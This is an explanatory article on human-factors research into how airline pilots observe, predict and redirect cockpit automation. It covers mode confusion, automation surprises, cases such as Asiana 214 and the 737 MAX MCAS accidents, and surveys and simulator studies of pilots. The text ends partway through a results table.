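# How human operators see and understand what automation is doing: findings from human-factors research

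## What does it mean for an operator to be able to observe automation?

Observability is how well the people supervising an automated system can tell, from the feedback they get, what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers developed the idea mainly by studying airline pilots whose own autopilots had surprised them, though similar trouble turns up in operating theatres and on ships' bridges. (Control engineers use the same word for a mathematical property: whether one can work out a system's internal state from its outputs.)

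This research was prompted by experiences like that of a Boeing 737 crew descending into Denver. Their route required them to cross a waypoint called DANDD at 17,000 feet, and they had set the automation to fly the descent. Close to the waypoint, the aircraft dropped out of its vertical mode and sank to nearly 16,000 feet before the pilots realised. The captain disconnected the autopilot and climbed back in time. "Reviewing the incident, we still don't know what happened," the captain wrote. The crew could name the mode they had ended up in, a basic one that holds the aircraft's pitch and does not follow the planned descent. They did not know why the automation had switched to it, and no sound had accompanied the change.

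The report appears in the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *Awareness and Actions a' La Mode* (2018), a newsletter issue about what pilots call the "What is it doing now?" syndrome. NASA does not verify such reports, so they are weaker evidence of what the machine did than of what the crew understood, which is the subject here.

The Denver pilots were exercising supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, contrast this with manual control, where people act on what they perceive and learn from their actions how the system responds. Supervisors are outside this loop of perception and action. When paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor into control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many had relied on. They had to relearn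 the process from instruments, which did not necessarily show what they needed to diagnose a failure.

A mode is a setting that determines which rules the automation follows and how it responds to inputs. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe an airliner on which pilots use one display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same on the display, and the active mode determines which one the aircraft flies. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is roughly 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who has the wrong mode in mind could descend about four times as fast as intended. This would be a mode error, an action that is right for the mode the operator believes is active but wrong for the actual mode.

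### The equipment on the flight deck

Sherry and Donnelly (2019), in *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes*, describe airliner automation as a set of layers added over time. The lowest layer stabilises the aircraft and regulates the engines from instant to instant. Above it, the autopilot and autothrottle handle the next few minutes of flight, and flight management, the top layer, handles the whole route. Crews can engage and disengage these functions in up to 16 combinations.

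The flight management system (FMS) is the computer that stores the planned route and can steer the aircraft along it. Each pilot has a control display unit, a keyboard and screen used to enter the route with its altitudes and speeds. The unit's data are spread over many pages that the pilot has to call up. A map display shows the route and the aircraft's progress along it.

The autopilot moves the control surfaces and the autothrottle sets engine power. Depending on the mode, they hold a speed either by varying the power or by leaving the power alone and raising or lowering the nose. With the second method, if the engines are at idle, the aircraft descends as steeply as it must to hold the speed.

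Pilots select modes on the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons that other manufacturers call by other names, such as "flight control panel" (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). The knobs set targets for airspeed, heading, altitude and vertical speed, but a target has no effect until a mode that uses it is active. Some modes use a single target. "Heading select" turns the aircraft to a heading, and "level change" takes it to a new altitude. In two other modes, the FMS flies the aircraft. LNAV (lateral navigation) follows the route across the ground, and VNAV (vertical navigation) follows the planned climbs and descents. Crews tend to use LNAV and VNAV where they can plan far ahead, as in cruise, and the simpler modes near airports, where controllers change their instructions at short notice.

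Modes also change without anyone touching the panel. Some of these uncommanded mode transitions are routine, as when the aircraft reaches its target altitude and the automation switches from climbing to holding level. Others protect the aircraft. On a Boeing 737-300, if the pilot has selected a vertical speed so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the automation switches from vertical-speed mode to level-change mode, and the rate of climb or descent may then change sharply.

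Pilots keep track of the automation's modes on the flight mode annunciator (FMA), a strip of short text labels on each pilot's main flight display. It shows the active modes for pitch, roll and thrust, and the armed modes, which take over when some condition is met. An advisory committee to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the FMA as the place where crews find out "who is doing what". The committee adds that manufacturers have made this harder by building in so many modes with such complicated relations between them.

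### What pilots ask

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines over three years. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on their workload and errors. Wiener liked to say that pilots in these cockpits most often asked three questions about the automation: what it was doing, why, and what would come next. Sarter and Woods repeat the remark and add a fourth question: how in the world did we get into that mode?

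These questions are a workable test of a design because each requires different information. A display has to show the active modes and their targets for the operator to see what the automation is doing. Understanding why requires the rule, condition or earlier entry that led to the behavior. Predicting what the automation will do next requires knowing which modes are armed and how close the aircraft is to triggering them, and understanding how it got into a mode requires a history of what happened before. The flight mode annunciator (FMA) shows the current state fairly well and gives some indication of what comes next. It doesn't show the reasons for a mode change or any past changes, so a pilot who missed one has to reconstruct it from memory.

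A 737-300 pilot described an example to Sarter and Woods. Air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so but left the old cruise altitude in the FMS. When the aircraft later reached the displayed point for starting its descent, it stayed level, even though autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV were all engaged. By the time the pilots found the cause, they had passed the point and the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started down, the FMS commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which caused an alert at air traffic control and pushed the airspeed up to its limit. The crew could see that the aircraft was not descending, but the cause was a cruise altitude they had entered before the flight plan changed. The steep descent that followed also seems to have been hard to foresee.

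It can be hard to tell how a crew got into a mode because some modes can be entered in several ways. Sarter and Woods count three for OPEN DESCENT, a mode on the Airbus A320. A pilot can select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or pull the speed knob while a mode called EXPEDITE is active. If the aircraft is already within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, selecting a lower one is enough. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot of the A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 entered the mode in this last way without knowing it. The engines went to idle, the automation held speed by descending, and the crew understood what had happened only ten seconds before impact.

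Both cases are automation surprises, events in which the automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. They resulted from mode confusion, a mismatch between the mode or behaviour the operator assumes and the real one. The pilots lacked mode awareness, which means knowing the current mode and what the automation will do in it, including when it will change mode. Anticipating mode changes became important as automation developed. Early automation had few modes and changed between them only on command, so an operator who remembered the last command knew the mode. Later automation also responds to altitude, airspeed and its own protection limits, so the operator has to keep checking the mode.

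### Available data and observable automation

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) distinguishes observability from data availability. Data are available if they are present in some form somewhere. The cruise altitude on a page of the control display unit and the OPEN DESCENT label on the FMA were both available in this sense. Observability concerns the mental work a person must do to get meaning from the data, and it depends on the data, the observer and the circumstances together. The paper's test of observability is whether the displays help people notice more than they were specifically looking for.

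They judge that the FMA fails that test and name it as an example of very low observability. Reports to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System partly support this judgement. In one, the crew of an ERJ-145, a regional jet, began a descent to 3,000 feet after both pilots had confirmed the altitude setting. At some point the label on the FMA changed to PITCH. Neither pilot saw it, and the aircraft began to climb. They eventually noticed that the airspeed had dropped by about 20 knots, but by then they were some 900 feet above their assigned altitude. In another report, a 737-800 crew approaching New York's JFK airport missed a similar change while looking for a small aircraft that controllers had warned them about. The FMA may be adequate for a pilot who is expecting a change and looking at the strip, but these pilots had good reason to be looking elsewhere.

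The ERJ-145 crew also concluded that both pilots should get back to monitoring heading, altitude and airspeed. Woods and Sarter doubt that telling pilots to look harder helps much in a changing environment. They also found that crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays of the automation's state, as happened in both of these reports. Crews who discover it this way do so late and may have too little time to recover.

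Sometimes operators look at the data and still don't learn what they need. Pilots told Sarter and Woods about entries that the flight management system had rejected because three slightly different software versions were in service, each requiring its own format. The system displayed "Invalid Entry", which was accurate, but pilots said it did not help them find the right format.

An operator can read the mode labels correctly and still not know what the automation will do. In *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, an MD-11 first officer described an automatic landing in which the flight mode annunciator (FMA) showed the proper landing mode and the automation went through its usual steps. At 20 to 30 feet above the runway, the autopilot raised the nose as it should, then abruptly lowered it before the wheels touched, and disconnected. The aircraft bounced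 and the crew flew a go-around. A mode label shows what the automation is set up to do, but a malfunctioning system can do something else without the label changing.

### Seeing and redirecting

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that automation that has to work with people must be designed from the beginning to be both observable and directable. Directability means that users can redirect the machine's activities fluently when they see a need to step in. Christoffersen and Woods also reject the habit of blaming poor performance on "human error". In their view, many such systems work adequately only because the people in them are resourceful enough to make up for uncommunicative machines.

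Directability can fail even when observability does not. Another crew in the Sarter and Woods survey was on final descent in approach mode, in which the autopilot follows the radio beams that lead to the runway. A controller told them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left to make space for other traffic. They knew which mode they were in and that they had to leave it, but when they tried altitude hold and heading select, neither would engage. They switched off all the automation, close to the ground and short of time. Woods and Sarter's longer list of pilots' remarks includes similar complaints, such as "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

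CAAS, the Singapore aviation regulator, drew on a set of cases for its guidance *Mode awareness and energy state mgt aspects of flight deck*. In almost all of them, crews either could not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to correct the error through its controls. Christoffersen and Woods make the same distinction, although the guidance does not include a count of how many crews had each problem.

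How much directability an operator needs is less settled. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, asks in its position paper *Crew awareness of authority over systems affecting flight path energy* that pilots be able to override or disengage automated systems instantly. Woods and Sarter consider an off switch alone a poor form of cooperation, because the person must either leave the whole job to the machine or take over a deteriorating situation without help. They want users to be able to make both small and large corrections while the automation keeps working. The two demands are compatible. In the Denver descent, disconnecting the autopilot was enough to correct the problem, and a subtler control would probably have been slower.

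### Predictability, situation awareness and explanation

Christoffersen and Woods treat knowing what the automation will do next as part of observability. Other sources list predictability separately. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a report from the SafeTeam aviation project, names observability, predictability and directability as three properties. *Ten challenges for making automation a ‘team player’ in joint human-agent activity* (2020) lists mutual predictability, directability and common ground as requirements, where common ground means the knowledge and assumptions the parties share.

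The separation has some merit, because predictability depends on how regular the behaviour is. An autopilot that levels off at every altitude the pilot selects is predictable to anyone who knows the rule, with or without a display. The reversion from vertical speed to level change also follows a fixed rule, but it still surprises pilots because applying the rule requires knowing how near the airspeed is to its limit at that moment. When behaviour depends on conditions that operators cannot keep in their heads, they need feedback as well as regularity.

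Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and projecting what comes next. It is a state of the person, and it covers terrain, weather and traffic as well as the automation. A pilot writing in Air Facts Journal describes managing two kinds of awareness in parallel. The older kind is knowing where the aircraft is and where it is going, and the newer kind is knowing where the autoflight system has the aircraft placed and how the system will fly it. A pilot can be sound in one and not the other. For example, a captain departing from Washington's Reagan airport pressed the button for navigation mode twice, but the aircraft stayed in heading mode, on course for prohibited airspace. The captain knew exactly where they were from the map and the river below, and knew which mode was active. But the captain did not know why navigation mode would not engage until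 some minutes later, when the first officer found a navigation selector in the wrong position.

An explanation would have helped that captain, but an operator can often do without one. The moving map shows where the aircraft will go but not why, and Woods and Sarter cite it as the model of an observable display because pilots can check it at a glance and spot trouble. An explanation may also be complete but come too late, as when an engineer explains a fault after landing to the crew who had to deal with it in flight. Explanation is the main concern of explainable AI, a family of methods meant to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people.

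### Two opposite meanings of "transparency"

Designers who want to make automation observable often say that they want it to be transparent, but the word has two conflicting meanings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report on nuclear power plants, distinguishes them. In human factors, transparency means seeing into the automation, so that its goals, activities, inner workings and effects are visible to the operator. In teleoperation and computer networking, it means seeing through the automation, which works so smoothly that people feel they are dealing directly with the task. If a design were perfectly transparent in this second sense, the operator would see nothing of the automation. To avoid confusion, the report recommends an older word, "apparency", for the first sense, but "transparency" remains the usual term.

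Automation that fails safely can run unseen and leave operators free for other work. Few people would want to supervise every correction a stabilising system makes. Hidden automation is dangerous when it fails unsafely. Lee and Seppelt recount how an electronic chart on the cruise ship Royal Majesty combined several sources into one clear picture of the ship's course. When the satellite signal dropped out, the system began estimating position from speed and heading, but the picture looked as good as before. The crew followed it for more than 24 hours, despite lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground.

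Skraaning and colleagues apply the distinction to MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Emails between the system's developers and the regulator, shown at a US Senate committee meeting, indicate that the developers deliberately chose seeing-through transparency so that MCAS would work without pilots being aware of it.

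## How does automation come to surprise the people supervising it?

MCAS moved the 737 MAX's horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that balances the aircraft in pitch, without a command from the pilots. The first research on mode error dealt mostly with simpler devices, such as word processors, that acted only on command and changed mode only when the user changed it. In some text editors, for example, pressing "x" types the letter in one mode and deletes a character in another. A user who has lost track of the mode deletes something by mistake, but usually sees it at once and can undo it.

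Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that this view had become too narrow. Losing track of a word processor's mode does no harm until the user presses a key, but an airliner keeps flying in whatever mode is active, so a pilot with the wrong mode in mind can also go wrong by doing nothing. A wrong entry may also take much longer to have a visible effect. Early automation displayed its modes in one place and responded quickly to a wrong input, but a modern flight management system (FMS) can fly most of a route on entries the crew made before departure.

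Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, trace mode problems to three difficulties: operators may misidentify the current mode, misunderstand how the system behaves in it, or fail to predict what the next mode change will bring. Reading the mode label correctly addresses only the first. They also point out that a complex machine has many components with their own modes, so its state at any moment is the full set of active modes. A pilot who is wrong about just one of them can still be surprised.

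### One uncommanded transition, step by step

When Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737-300 pilots about surprises, 28 of the reports concerned uncommanded mode transitions. The transition pilots mentioned most often was the reversion from vertical-speed mode to level-change mode.

Suppose that an aircraft is climbing at 250 knots and the pilot selects a vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute. The autopilot now raises or lowers the nose to hold that rate, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold the airspeed. Suppose also that the engines, at full climb power, can sustain only 1,500 feet per minute at this speed. The autopilot can still deliver 2,500 for a while by raising the nose further, but the extra height has to be paid for with speed. The energy balance is

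rate of climb + (V/g) × rate of change of speed = (thrust − drag) × V / weight

where V is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. The right-hand side is what the engines can support, here 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot has asked for 1,000 more than that, so the speed must fall, by about three-quarters of a knot every second or 45 knots in a minute. During that minute the aircraft climbs at exactly the rate the pilot selected. The only sign of trouble is on the airspeed display.

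When the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the automation switches to level change, which uses the nose to hold airspeed instead of the vertical speed the pilot selected. In a climb, the autopilot lowers the nose to regain speed, and the climb rate drops to 1,500 feet per minute or less. The flight mode annunciator (FMA) shows the switch by replacing one abbreviation with another. If the crew needed the selected rate to cross a waypoint at an assigned altitude, they will cross it too low. If speed builds up too much in a descent, the same mode change raises the nose, and the descent becomes shallower than the crew intended.

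The pilot's last action was to select a vertical speed, and the aircraft responded as expected. When the automation later switches to level change, the crew will catch it only if someone is looking at the flight mode annunciator (FMA) as the label changes or notices the new climb rate. Up to this point the crew has had an automation surprise but has not made a mode error. A mode error occurs if the pilot sees the weak climb and turns the vertical-speed knob to correct it, because level change does not use the vertical-speed target.

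The reversion helps protect aircraft from losing too much energy in a climb. In 2004, a regional jet crashed at Jefferson City, Missouri, after its crew had climbed in vertical-speed mode. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that this misuse of the mode had let the aircraft reach 41,000 feet with critically little energy. Removing the reversion to avoid surprising pilots would expose them to that danger.

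### Overridden targets, shared labels and missing indications

Some surprises occur without a mode change. On the 737-300, the altitude selected on the mode control panel limits every climb and descent that VNAV flies. If a crew programs a descent correctly in the FMS and engages VNAV but leaves the panel set to the cruise altitude, the aircraft stays level and slows down when it reaches the point where the descent should begin. The limit is a protective measure, but Sarter and Woods heard from pilots who had not realised that the panel setting overrides the programmed one. Similarly, the aircraft does not descend if pilots engage the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude on the panel.

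The 737-300 crew whose aircraft flew past its descent point saw the same symptom, but the cause was an outdated cruise altitude on a page of the FMS. When an aircraft stays level instead of descending, the crew therefore cannot tell from that alone which of the two settings is wrong, and has to check both while the aircraft gets further above its planned path.

Pilots also reported the opposite problem, in which a value they had changed in one place did not carry over to another. For example, if a crew enters a lower speed on the cruise page, the descent page keeps its earlier speed. The aircraft then accelerates at the start of the descent, although the crew expected it to stay slow.

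Modes of different components can also interact so that the same action has different results a few seconds apart. During a 737-300 takeoff, the autothrottle advances the levers to takeoff power. At 64 knots it stops moving them and the label THR HOLD appears. A pilot who abandons the takeoff at 70 knots only has to pull the levers back. At 40 knots the pilot must also disconnect the autothrottle, because otherwise it will push the levers forward again. One pilot can also change a mode that the other selected. If one pilot pulls on the control column during a level-change climb, the autopilot enters another pitch mode, which holds the climb rate set by the column. The pilot who selected the climb then has to work out whether the aircraft will still level off at the altitude chosen for the earlier mode.

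An accurate label can cover more than one behaviour. VNAV, for example, can fly a descent in two ways. In a path descent, the autopilot uses the nose to stay on the planned path, and in a speed descent, it uses the nose to hold the speed and lets the path vary. VNAV is flying the descent in both cases, but a tailwind that raises the speed in a path descent will push the aircraft off its path in a speed descent. What THR HOLD implies for the flight also varies, because the autothrottle leaves the levers wherever they are, such as at high power in a takeoff.

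Partial failures can be harder still to notice, because some of them remove information without raising an alarm. Sarter and Woods describe the loss of the glideslope, the radio signal that marks the correct descent path to the runway, on the 737-300. Above 1,500 feet, the glideslope indicator and the steering bars disappear from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appears only on the standby instrument. The aircraft keeps descending at its current rate, which is about right at first, so its behaviour does not reveal the failure either. In their simulator sessions, some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking at the display. An empty space is a poor cue, especially when the missing symbol had been sitting still in the middle of its scale. Below 1,500 feet, the same failure disconnects both autopilots.

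### Autonomy, authority and weak feedback

Woods and Sarter argue that the potential for surprise is greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Their account also includes the automation's authority, meaning how much it has the power to do. They warn that designers who increase autonomy and authority must also increase observability.

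When a machine acts only on command, the operator knows when to check what it did. Automation that acts on its own removes that cue. The operator could still predict a change from a good mental model of the system or notice it on a good display, but without either, has to wait for the aircraft to do something odd. How far the aircraft has deviated by then depends on how much authority the automation has. A silent fault in a system with little authority leaves a small error to correct, while a fault in one that can move the stabiliser or take the engines to idle may leave very little time to respond.

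Automation can cause a bigger surprise when it copes well with a problem. Ice on one wing, or trouble in one engine, may leave an aircraft with more lift on one side than the other. The autopilot keeps the wings level by applying a steadily larger correction, so the flight looks normal to the crew. When the autopilot can't correct any further, the pilots take over an aircraft that is already hard to control, with no warning of how much correction it needs. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control. A human copilot would probably have mentioned that the aircraft was getting heavy on one side.

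Researchers also describe an escalation principle. As a situation becomes more unusual or develops faster, people need more information and have to communicate more, so any extra work the automation requires falls on them when they have the least time for it. This helps to explain how a design can seem adequate for years. On an ordinary day, a missed mode change causes a deviation of a few hundred feet or some embarrassment. The same mistake leads to an accident only when combined with fatigue, an awkward clearance or a second failure, and skilled crews usually stop the sequence before then.

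The evidence for this account shows how surprises happen more clearly than how much each factor contributes. It comes from pilots' reports, simulator studies and accidents, where a gap in knowledge and a weak display usually occur together. Their effects are hard to separate even in principle, because good feedback teaches operators how a system works, and operators who know how it works get more information from poor feedback.

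### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB's report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, describes a visual approach in clear weather. Air traffic control had asked the crew to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly and reached that point well above the normal three-degree glidepath.

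The pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet, the altitude they would need if they abandoned the approach. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The case summary *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* and the NTSB's account together give the sequence of autothrottle modes.

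| What the pilot did | Autothrottle mode that followed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flew the approach before the mode change | SPD | Autothrottle holds the selected airspeed |
| Selected flight level change | THR | Aircraft starts to climb towards 3,000 feet |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | HOLD | Levers stay at idle and nothing automatic controls airspeed |
| Lowered the nose | HOLD | Aircraft descends faster and, once the descent settles, keeps losing speed |

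The third step mattered most because pulling the levers to idle put the autothrottle into HOLD, as *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* explains. The pilot pulled them to stop an unwanted climb, but this also ended automatic speed control. Neither the two pilots nor the observer sitting with them noticed the new label. AIN's *Asiana 214* suggests that the pilot monitoring probably missed the earlier mode change while waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps.

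The crew could still have restored speed control, even without knowing they had lost it, by following Asiana's procedure for visual approaches. It required them to switch off both flight directors, which display steering guidance to each pilot, at the same time. According to AIN, this would have reset the autothrottle and cleared the hold. Few pilots would guess that a switch for steering guidance could affect engine power. The pilot flying called for the flight director off, but the two were never off together.

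At 500 feet the airspeed had just reached the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet per minute, when it needed about 700. At about 200 feet the crew realized they were low and slow. They did not begin a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The speed was not protected because the autothrottle was in HOLD, but the airspeed was displayed throughout. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Its statement of probable cause begins with the crew's mismanagement of the descent and includes the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". The contributing factors it lists include the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, and how poorly Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described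 them. Asiana's usual practices may also have contributed. *Operational Factors*, an NTSB slide briefing, records that the airline's policy was to use automation as much as possible and that pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Asiana crew, who had a label they could have read, the Lion Air crew in 2018 had no label for MCAS and did not know it existed. Skraaning and colleagues explain that Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward and higher on the wing, which made the aircraft more likely to pitch up too steeply. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. It worked only in manual flight, when pilots would least expect automation to move the controls.

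MCAS used a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents this sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. It could stop after ten seconds and start again five seconds later, for as long as the false reading lasted. Boeing had left MCAS out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. It had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but combined it with the failure indicator for an existing trim system. An alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet.

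By the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash in 2019, pilots had been told about MCAS and how to stop it by switching off the electric trim and turning the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. At the speed the aircraft had reached, the air loads on the tail were too great for this to work. The crew switched the electric trim back on to regain control, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two MCAS crashes killed 346 people. Secrecy about the system does much to explain the first crash, but the second shows that operators need controls strong enough to stop the automation as well as knowledge of what it is doing.

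Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, use the 737 MAX accidents to illustrate what they call literal-minded automation, a system that cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. MCAS's response would have been correct if the aircraft's nose had been too high, but in both accidents it was not. Some people said afterwards that the automation had not failed, which is true only if "the automation" means the software and excludes the sensor, the alerts and the means of overriding it.

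Skraaning and colleagues still defend hidden automation in some settings, such as the electronic stability control in cars, which saves thousands of lives a year. They speculate that MCAS might have been safe to keep hidden if it had required consistent readings from several sensors. That seems plausible for this fault, but crews would have been just as helpless against a fault the designers had not foreseen.

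### What investigators could establish at Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into high ground on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Sarter and Woods cite the crash, along with the one at Bangalore, as an example of the new accidents that become possible as automation modes multiply. The case for mode confusion is strong, because the approach called for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. The A320 showed both quantities on the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looks like 2.5 degrees.

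The French commission of inquiry nevertheless could not determine for certain why the descent was so steep. It considered confusion between the two modes fairly probable. The crew might have forgotten to change from vertical speed to angle, or tried to change and failed. They might instead have known which mode was active but selected the wrong number. The commission thought a fault in the control panel highly unlikely but did not rule it out.

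All of these explanations fit the same flight path. Investigators can work out how an aircraft descended, but they can tell what the pilots believed only if the pilots said something revealing or did something that makes sense in just one mode. Both Strasbourg pilots died, whereas the Asiana pilots survived and could describe what they had expected the autothrottle to do, so the NTSB has better evidence for calling their loss of speed control unintended. The inference that the Bangalore pilot entered OPEN DESCENT unknowingly has the same weakness as the Strasbourg one.

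### The 2013 review of flight path management

This uncertainty also affects any count of mode-related accidents. The broadest attempt is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which updated a 1996 FAA study. The working group drew on accident and incident reports, observations of normal flights, and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. Its members came from regulators, airlines, pilots' unions and manufacturers, including Boeing and Airbus. Sarter and Woods were also members, so the report's agreement with their earlier work is not fully independent evidence.

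The group found mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents it reviewed, a figure that does not apply to airline accidents in general. Selecting the wrong mode is also not quite the same as being confused about which mode is active. In more than half of the accidents, investigators had found that the pilots were "out of the control loop" and not ready to take over. Airlines told the group that indirect mode changes were common, such as VNAV changing from a path descent to a speed descent because the aircraft could not stay on the path.

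Manufacturers and airlines had tried to deal with the problem since 1996. Some newer aircraft showed selected targets only on the main flight display, so that pilots would look there instead of at the panel, and some airlines had pilots call out every mode change. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group judged these measures only partly successful. It recommended better training and procedures in the short term, and fewer, simpler modes with better feedback about mode changes in the longer term.

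The observations of normal flights are perhaps the most useful part, because they include crews who avoided trouble. Mode use contributed to more than 40 per cent of the poor or marginal ratings crews received for using automation in climb and in descent. Calling out and cross-checking the modes, as the procedures required, did not fully protect crews from mode confusion. Those who avoided it knew more than the procedures demanded and briefed one another in advance on what the automation would do. Several airlines told the group that they had stressed mode awareness so heavily that pilots were paying too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

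## What have studies of pilots and drivers found?

Most accounts of automation surprise come from accidents or from incidents that someone chose to report. To learn how common surprises are among ordinary crews, researchers have sent pilots questionnaires and tested them in simulators. Most of this work dates from the late 1980s and the 1990s and involved early airliners with a flight management system (FMS). Manufacturers have since changed some of the displays.

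### Surveys of Boeing pilots

As part of Wiener's study of Boeing 757 crews, volunteer pilots at two airlines completed a questionnaire in 1986 and again in 1987, rating 36 statements on a five-point agreement scale. Between the two rounds, their average experience on the 757 rose from 500 to 1,100 hours. Among pilots who had flown the aircraft for more than a year, about 55 per cent agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that they did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system.

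Unreliable equipment does not seem to have been the main cause. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reported that the automation worked as advertised and rarely failed. Pilots were concerned instead that they had less time to look outside near airports, that air traffic control often kept them from using vertical navigation (VNAV), and that their training emphasized the automation's features at the expense of basics.

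Ratings alone don't show what surprised a pilot, so Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to rate the same two statements and describe every surprise they could remember. They sent out 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies (15 per cent). Pilots who had surprises to report may have been more likely to reply.

In this group, 67 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods describe these ratings as basically a replication of Wiener's. That is fair for the first statement, but the second figure is more than twice Wiener's 20 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because his figure leaves out pilots new to the aircraft. Of the 104 pilots who had never flown another "glass cockpit" aircraft, one with computer displays and an FMS, 54 per cent said there were modes they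 did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of those who had, although there were only 19 in the second group.

Sarter and Woods sorted the pilots' descriptions by subject and left out any problem that only one pilot had mentioned.

| Subject | Reports |
|---|---|
| Entering data into the FMS | 54 |
| How VNAV calculates and flies its path | 38 |
| Uncommanded mode transitions | 28 |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 |
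| Odd or abrupt commands from the flight director | 11 |
| Which target values are active | 10 |
| Too many methods for the same task | 10 |
| Values that do not carry over from one page to another | 9 |
| VNAV speed descents | 8 |
| Getting out of approach mode | 6 |
| Effects of partial failures | 3 |

VNAV caused the most trouble overall, because pilots also had difficulty switching between it and the simpler modes on the mode control panel. In 25 of the 38 reports about the VNAV path, pilots said they could not picture the descent the FMS had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what the FMS did to stay on the path. Another nine reports described aircraft that did not start descending at the displayed point.

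The counts reflect the problems pilots remembered, some of which were specific to that time and place. For example, many of the 54 data-entry reports arose from the airline's mix of software versions. Other problems are probably undercounted, because pilots could not report mode changes they never noticed. According to Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of changes on the flight mode annunciator (FMA), even though a green box briefly appears around each new label.

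To check the pilots' recollections, Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 during 15 simulator sessions. Early on, the crews struggled with basics such as finding the right page or entering data in the right format. By the second half of the course, these problems had mostly gone, and the crews had trouble with much the same things as the airline's working pilots: when a mode was available, how to get out of it, what VNAV's target was, and which changes the automation would make by itself.

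Some trainees could explain how the autothrottle behaves in a normal take-off but could not work out what it would do in an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which means that a person can recite a fact but does not use it when it matters. A questionnaire would be unlikely to reveal this problem, since these trainees might have sincerely said that they understood the autothrottle.

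### A simulated flight with built-in tests

In their next study, published in 1994, Sarter and Woods created problems for pilots rather than waiting for them to occur. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for the airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six had nearly finished their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures.

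The researchers designed the flight around the problems from the survey. Some tests were tasks, such as joining a course or descending to avoid traffic. Others were questions, such as asking which labels the pilot expected to see next, and the researchers put these to the pilot at quiet moments without stopping the simulation. They wanted to know whether pilots could use their knowledge during a flight, which an examination on the ground would not have shown.

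Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. The results were much worse when the researchers asked about less common situations or what the automation would do next.

| Test | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle when aborting a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
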